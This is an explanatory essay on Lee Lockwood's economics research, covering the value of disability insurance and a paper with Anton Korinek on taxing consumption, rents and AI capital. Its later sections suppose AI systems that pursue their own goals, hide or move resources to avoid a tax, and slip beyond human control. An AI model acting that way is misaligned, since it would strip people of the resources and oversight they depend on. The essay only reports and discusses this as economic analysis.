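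Deshpande and Lockwood took data on consumption and earnings from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. They counted a condition as more severe if it limited the work of the household head or spouse "a lot" or prevented it entirely. For layoffs and money troubles they used Social Security records, which do not include the survey's question about work limits, so they counted a recipient's condition as more severe if officials approved the application at the first stage and less severe if the recipient won on appeal.

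Recipients with less severe conditions were about as badly off as those with more severe ones. Just before they started receiving benefits, their households consumed about $17,000 a year, compared with $16,400 for the more severe group. In the three years before, 10.2 percent of them had been through a mass layoff, compared with 7.3 percent of the more severe group, and they had more bankruptcies, foreclosures and evictions. People with similar health who received no benefits consumed nearly twice as much.

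To turn these comparisons into a value, Deshpande and Lockwood assumed that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to a household that consumes half as much as another, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 2. They also needed to know how much recipients would earn without benefits. For this they relied on earlier research by Eric French and Jae Song, who compared similar applicants whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient decision makers.

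They measure value by the surplus, which is how much more the government would have to spend on tax cuts to leave people as well off as the benefits do. They assess it from the point of view of someone who knows her level of education but not what will happen to her. For people who do not receive benefits, the table shows what would happen if they did.

| Group | Value of $1, relative to people without benefits | Yearly earnings without benefits | Yearly surplus per recipient |
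|---|---|---|---|
| More severe, receiving benefits | $1.95 | $3,600 | $9,900 |
| Less severe, receiving benefits | $1.88 | $6,600 | $7,700 |
| More severe, not receiving benefits | $1.64 | $22,600 | −$2,200 |
| Less severe, not receiving benefits | $0.98 | $58,800 | −$18,400 |

Benefits to the less severe group are thus worth 57 percent more than tax cuts of the same cost. The loss in the last row is larger than the $13,000 benefit because people would give up work to qualify, which would also reduce tax revenue. Deshpande and Lockwood also assume that the benefit is worth nothing to anyone who could earn more than the programs allow, which probably overstates this loss. They estimate that roughly half of the programs' insurance value comes from covering risks other than having a severe condition.

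The surplus stays positive for both groups even if the extra value of a dollar to recipients is only a quarter of the estimate, or if benefits reduce earnings by four times as much as French and Song found. Someone who feels that less severely ill recipients deserve less help could count each dollar to this group as worth as little as 65 cents and still find the benefits worthwhile.

The comparison between the two groups is much less certain. Economists disagree about whether money is worth more or less to people when they are ill. If it is worth 25 percent less to people with severe conditions, their surplus falls to about $4,300, below the less severe group's surplus of about $8,100. If it is worth 25 percent more, the figures are about $15,200 and $7,300, and leaving out severely ill people who now get nothing becomes a mistake. The survey also includes only 313 recipient households in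 the more severe group and 438 in the less severe one. The evidence that both kinds of benefits are valuable is stronger than the evidence that one is worth three quarters of the other.

The "less severe" recipients may also be sicker than their answers to a single survey question suggest. About a quarter of them had a more severe condition when they applied. Deshpande and Lockwood find that excluding these people lowers the total surplus from the less severe group by 26 percent but leaves it large. When they divide people into 30 health categories instead of two, differences among people in the same category still account for 51 percent of the programs' insurance value, down from 63 percent. Better medical data could lower this share further, though probably not to zero, given how many of the less severe recipients had lost jobs or homes.

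The value of these programs depends on who applies, so these findings don't mean that the programs should admit more people. Deshpande and Lockwood simulated a program with similar approval standards in which people applied regardless of their circumstances, and it lost $6,100 a year per recipient. When they assumed that only people with low earnings prospects would apply, as a limit on earnings might ensure, the program gained $5,900 a year per recipient. Earnings limits drove older men out of work in 1940, but they may also be a large part of what makes disability insurance worth its cost.

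The programs' value also depends on what other help is available. Some less severely ill recipients had been on unemployment insurance just before they applied. If longer unemployment benefits kept them from moving to disability insurance, the surplus from the less severe group would fall by a third. Disability insurance may therefore be a good way to protect people who have lost their livelihoods, but not the best way.

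### Newer papers

Disability recipients also get public health insurance, but Deshpande and Lockwood leave it out of their main estimates because many recipients would have had other subsidized care. Uninsured people can also receive charity care or leave medical bills unpaid, which reduces the financial harm of an illness. How much health insurance protects people's other spending is therefore an open question, which Lockwood addresses in a solo paper, "Health Insurance and Consumption Risk", forthcoming in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*.

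Lockwood's July 2024 CV still listed the other two projects as working papers. He wrote "Long-Run Intergenerational Effects of Social Security" with Fetter and Paul Mohnen, and "Renting Hedges Wage Risk" with Lorenz Kueng and Pinchuan Ong.

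## The paper with Anton Korinek on taxation and AI

Taxes fund programs such as disability insurance and Medicaid, and in the United States most of that revenue comes from taxing people's work. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood ask what governments should tax if AI greatly reduces the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest, now about a third, is the capital share, which goes to owners of machines, buildings, land and companies.

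Korinek and Lockwood estimate in their summary for Brookings that about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labor. Payroll taxes bring in about 36 percent of the total and the individual income tax about 49 percent. About a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income, and they attribute the rest to labor. That remainder includes tax on retirement income, some of which is a return on savings, so the estimate may be a little high.

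Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In Stage 1, machines take over most work, but people still own the capital and consume most of what the economy produces. In Stage 2, AI systems also use a growing share of output for purposes largely unrelated to human consumption, such as building ever more data centers and power plants. Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax consumption in Stage 1 and the AI systems' capital in Stage 2.

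### The limit on taxing work

In their model, output Y depends on capital K, labor L and productivity A:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α).

The exponent α is the capital share, so workers receive the fraction 1 − α of output. The parameter ε measures how much people cut their hours when a tax reduces their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10 percent fall in take-home pay reduces hours by about 5 percent.

A higher tax rate takes more of each dollar that people earn, but it also leaves fewer dollars to tax. Revenue therefore peaks at some rate. At the peak, a tax on labor raises this share of output:

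(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

With ε at 0.5, a labor tax can raise at most 50 percent of output when the capital share is one third, roughly its present level, and about 9.5 percent when the capital share is 0.9. Federal, state and local taxes now come to about 25 percent of US output. A labor tax could not raise that much if the labor share fell below about 29 percent, and at 29 percent it would take a tax rate of nearly 88 percent.

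The formula holds the capital stock fixed. Over many years, a smaller workforce would probably attract less investment, so the long-run ceiling is likely to be somewhat lower.

If AI made the economy a little more than five times as big, 9.5 percent of output would be worth as much as 50 percent is now. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that total wages could rise even as the labor share falls. They expect governments to look for other revenue anyway, because there would be more inequality to correct if most income went to owners of capital.

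### Why they prefer to tax consumption

Korinek and Lockwood advise against relying on a capital tax as the replacement in Stage 1, even though it is the obvious choice if most income goes to capital. Their reason depends on which kind of return the tax falls on. The normal return to capital is the risk-adjusted return just high enough to make an investment worthwhile. An economic rent is a return above what is needed for an activity to take place. Suppose investors will build a data center only if they expect at least 6 percent a year, and it earns 10 percent because its owner controls the only good site in the region. The extra 4 percentage points are rent. The government could tax them and the data center would still be worth building, but if it taxed the 6 percent, some investors would not build.

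A tax on the normal return also penalizes people for waiting to spend their money. At 5 percent interest, $100 grows to about $432 in 30 years. If the government takes 30 percent of the interest each year, the saver ends up with about $281. The tax reduces what she can buy after 30 years by 35 percent, but takes nothing if she spends the $100 today.

A constant consumption tax takes the same fraction of a person's spending whenever it occurs, so it gives people no reason to save less. Korinek and Lockwood show that it is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. If the consumption tax rate is τ, the matching rate on wages and existing wealth is τ/(1 + τ). For example, a 25 percent consumption tax is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on both. Unlike a wage tax, a consumption tax therefore falls on rich people who never work.

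Much of the consumption tax's appeal comes from its hidden levy on existing wealth. Korinek and Lockwood note that an unexpected rise in the tax implicitly taxes that wealth, but they decline to consider an open levy because people would see it as expropriation and might fear another. If people saw a rise in the consumption tax coming, some would spend early to avoid it, so the tax would do more harm in practice than in the model.

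Korinek and Lockwood prove that any constant tax on the normal return is worse than a combination of consumption and labor taxes. In their argument, the government abolishes the capital tax, raises the consumption tax to replace it and adjusts the labor tax so that an hour of work buys as much as before. With suitable payments from the government, everyone can still afford what they used to consume. Saving now earns its full return, so some people are better off and nobody is worse off.

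The proof assumes that people can borrow freely, that nobody's earning power changes relative to anyone else's, and that everyone is equally willing to shift spending over time. In the appendix to the Brookings version, Korinek and Lockwood admit that some people might lose if any of these assumptions is false. They are strong assumptions for a period of mass displacement, and the people in Lockwood's earlier papers are often short of money because they have lost a job or their health. Korinek and Lockwood also mention that the prominent tax economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez favor taxing capital income without exempting the normal return.

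The case for taxing consumption becomes much stronger if nobody works. Suppose one family's capital pays for $90,000 of consumption a year and another's for $10,000, and the government divides the revenue from a consumption tax equally between them. At a tax rate of 100 percent, they consume $70,000 and $30,000, and at 900 percent, $54,000 and $46,000. Such rates would destroy the incentive to work in an economy with workers, but they do no damage in the model without work, so the government can come as close to full equality as it likes.

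Real governments could not go nearly that far, because people would evade the tax or make more things at home. Korinek and Lockwood therefore also consider a consumption tax with an upper limit. If inequality remains once the government reaches the limit, it should tax the normal return as well. A small tax on capital income does almost no harm at first, because saving was undistorted before, while even a little redistribution helps. The harm grows as the rate rises, and the government should stop raising it when a further increase would do more harm than good. Economists call this a second-best policy, meaning one that makes sense only because a better one is ruled out.

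Korinek and Lockwood calculate that, even without more redistribution, a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to replace all current US taxes. People often object that consumption taxes fall hardest on the poor, who spend most of what they have. Korinek and Lockwood reply that a government can tax each person's income minus net savings at progressive rates, or use the revenue for programs that help poorer people.

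They also expect taxing different goods at different rates to become more useful. Most economists now favor nearly uniform rates, partly because taxes are kept fairly low to avoid discouraging work. But the harm from a distortion rises roughly with the square of the tax rate, so a tax twice as high does about four times the damage. For example, a high uniform tax would encourage people to wash dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher, because the government taxes the machine but not the time. Higher taxes on goods that people use in time-consuming activities could partly correct this. Weinzierl doubts that such refinements would be worth the trouble, and he may be right if AI makes the economy so rich that moderate tax rates are enough.

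### Taxing rents

Taxes on rents are attractive in both stages because they need not discourage investment. Land is the classic source of rent, since nobody can produce more of it. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and unique datasets, as well as the profits of AI companies with little competition. They say governments have had little reason to separate rents from other capital income while capital receives only a third of output. Separating them could become worthwhile if capital received nearly all output.

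Rents are hard to distinguish from rewards for risk. An AI company may earn enormous profits after many similar companies have failed, and investors may have funded all of them only because they hoped for such a success. A tax on the winner's profits would then discourage future investment. One solution in theory is a cash-flow tax, which lets companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, but not interest payments. At a 30 percent rate, the government in effect pays 30 percent of the cost and receives 30 percent of the proceeds, so an investment that was barely worthwhile without the tax remains worthwhile with it. But the government must also share the losses of companies that fail, which is hard to arrange.

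### Harvesting the capital of AI systems

A consumption tax raises little if people consume only a small part of what AI produces. This could happen if a few owners already had everything they wanted to buy and reinvested nearly all their profits. It could also happen if AI systems ran companies by themselves and accumulated resources for their own goals.

Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which one AI entity owns all the capital and people live entirely on the tax it pays. Each year the entity spends a fixed fraction of output on its own goals. After that spending, each dollar of capital has become R dollars by the end of the year. If the tax rate is τ and the capital stock is K, people consume τRK this year and (1 − τ)RK remains for next year. The government has to choose how much to take now and how much to leave to grow, as when cutting timber from a growing forest.

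People in the model value well-being next year at β times as much as well-being this year, and a given percentage rise in consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being. The best tax rate is then the one that maximizes

ln τ + [β/(1 − β)] · ln(1 − τ).

A higher rate increases ln τ, because people get more now, but it reduces ln(1 − τ), because the capital grows more slowly. The sum is highest at

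τ = 1 − β.

Economists often put β at about 0.96, which gives a tax of 4 percent. At 0.99, the tax would be 1 percent. The rate depends on people's patience, not on the AI's productivity or goals.

A 4 percent tax is heavier than it sounds because it applies to the whole stock of capital every year. If $100 of capital grows to $120, the tax takes $4.80, which is 24 percent of the gain.

The result also depends on how willing people are to consume less now in return for more later. Korinek and Lockwood consider it more realistic to assume that people are half as willing as in the main model. Under that assumption, if capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent. People will be much richer later anyway, so they have more reason to consume now. In the example above, the tax would take about $12.70 of the $20 gain, and capital would grow by about 7 percent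 a year instead of 15. After about 14 years, people would receive less than under the 4 percent tax.

The AI entity in the model spends the same fraction of output on its own goals whatever the tax rate. A real one might respond to a tax by spending its resources sooner, or by moving or hiding them, so the figures of 4 and 11 percent are better as illustrations than as targets.

### Which AI taxes fit which stage

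Politicians and economists have proposed many taxes on AI, and the model gives a simple way to sort them. In Stage 1, governments should tax what consumers buy but not what businesses use to produce it. The table classifies five common proposals.

| Proposal | What the government would tax | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Text, images or video that AI generates for consumers | Stage 1 |
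| Digital services tax | Consumers' payments for AI services | Stage 1 |
| Robot services tax | Services such as robotic home cleaning | Stage 1 |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly Stage 2 |
| Compute tax | Computing hardware and resources | Mainly Stage 2 |

Tokens are the small units in which AI models process text. A token tax fits Stage 1 only if businesses are exempt. A manufacturer that paid it would add the cost to its prices, and its customers would then pay sales tax on the higher price. The manufacturer might also work less efficiently to avoid the tax. Value-added taxes already solve these problems by refunding businesses for the tax on their purchases, so governments could add AI services to them fairly easily.

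Compute taxes do the opposite by making AI infrastructure more expensive to build. In the Brookings summary, Korinek and Lockwood compare them to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They allow for compute taxes in Stage 1 only as a second-best option, if something limits the consumption tax.

Korinek and Lockwood are more enthusiastic about public ownership. A sovereign wealth fund, which is a state investment fund, could hold shares in AI companies. It would earn most when AI did well, which is also when revenue from taxes on work would be falling as a share of output. Under "universal basic capital", individuals would own such shares directly. Companies could also sign windfall clauses, which are promises to share exceptional profits. All of these could act as insurance against an uncertain future. But a government would still have to find the money to buy shares, and it can't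 count on windfall clauses because signing them is voluntary.

The scheme assumes that labor's share of income will fall a long way. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, rejects the usual case for AI taxes, including the claims that labor's share has already declined and that the tax code favors capital. Korinek and Lockwood say in their summary that labor's share has fallen in recent decades. Their main results describe what to do if it falls much further, so they don't depend on this past decline, but the urgency of their advice does. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, a later NBER working paper, is more cautious. It compares several long-term scenarios, with different combinations of faster growth, job losses and a higher capital share, and considers which policies would still work under uncertainty.

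### Weinzierl's objections

Weinzierl discussed a draft of the paper in September 2025. He agreed that governments would probably need to tax consumption more, but thought supporting displaced workers would be the harder problem. In the model, the government gives everyone the same payment, which he described as a universal basic income. He would prefer to subsidize work, including activities that give people a sense of meaning but pay little today. He suspects that a permanent basic income would do too little to help societies adjust to a world where most people don't work.

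The final version gives a partial answer in a footnote. Korinek and Lockwood cite Korinek's earlier research with Megan Juelfs, which found that governments should tie payments to work only if work has benefits that people fail to take into account. Work might make society more stable, for example, or give people a structure whose value they underestimate. Otherwise, people are better off choosing whether to work. The disagreement therefore depends on whether work has these benefits, and Weinzierl could reply that it does. To settle it, economists would need evidence on how people fare after long periods with a secure income and no job.

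Weinzierl also thinks the proposed taxes are less radical than the draft implied. Most rich countries already have value-added taxes, and the United States exempts so much saving that its income tax resembles a consumption tax for most households. Governments also tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, whatever the theory recommends. He thinks they do so partly so that the public sees the economic system as legitimate, which would matter even more if a few owners of AI became immensely rich.

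Korinek and Lockwood accept much of this in the final version and thank him for it. They write that current tax systems may be "relatively well-positioned" for transformative AI, and that corporate income tax could be a starting point for taxing AI systems, since it already applies to legal entities that are not human. One important difference, they note, is that corporate tax roughly exempts the normal return by letting companies deduct depreciation and interest, while the harvesting tax would deliberately take part of that return. They do not address his argument about legitimacy, which could justify taxing capital in Stage 1 even if that slowed growth somewhat.

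Weinzierl's most basic objection concerns Stage 2, where he asks why AI systems beyond human control would pay tax. He sees little difficulty in taxing capital if people still control the AI. Korinek and Lockwood's model can also describe a human-controlled case, such as an AI industry with a few very rich owners. They also apply it to a nonprofit that runs an AI system for everyone's benefit and would pay out the fraction 1 − β of its resources each year.

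Korinek and Lockwood do not fully answer the problem of AI systems that pursue their own goals, because they assume that the government can collect the tax. Corporate tax works because courts can seize a company's assets and punish the people who run it. A government that could do the same to an AI system would not have lost control of it. The harvesting result is therefore useful only if people keep enough power to enforce the tax, and tax policy alone can't ensure that they do.

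### Taxes to steer AI, and Lockwood's later work

Governments can also use taxes to change how companies develop AI. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, whom the Cato Institute quotes, supports a compute tax to slow automation. Korinek and Lockwood discuss such policies only briefly, citing Korinek's work with Joseph Stiglitz. A robot tax might encourage companies to develop tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, but this stops helping once labor has lost most of its value. Korinek and Lockwood leave out taxes meant to make AI less dangerous, so their argument against compute taxes in Stage 1 applies only to using them to raise money. A government might still want a compute tax to slow the development of dangerous systems, but it couldn't use their model to judge whether the benefit would be worth the lost investment.

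Korinek makes the same division in slides from 2026. He lists the paper with Lockwood under raising revenue and puts taxes that discourage harms or steer technology in a separate category. Lockwood's TIAA biography suggests that his interests now extend to that category, but he has not yet published a paper on it. The tax paper is his only one on AI listed in the September 2026 version of EconPapers' *Details about Lee M. Lockwood*. His other working paper from 2026 is the study of Social Security's effects across generations.
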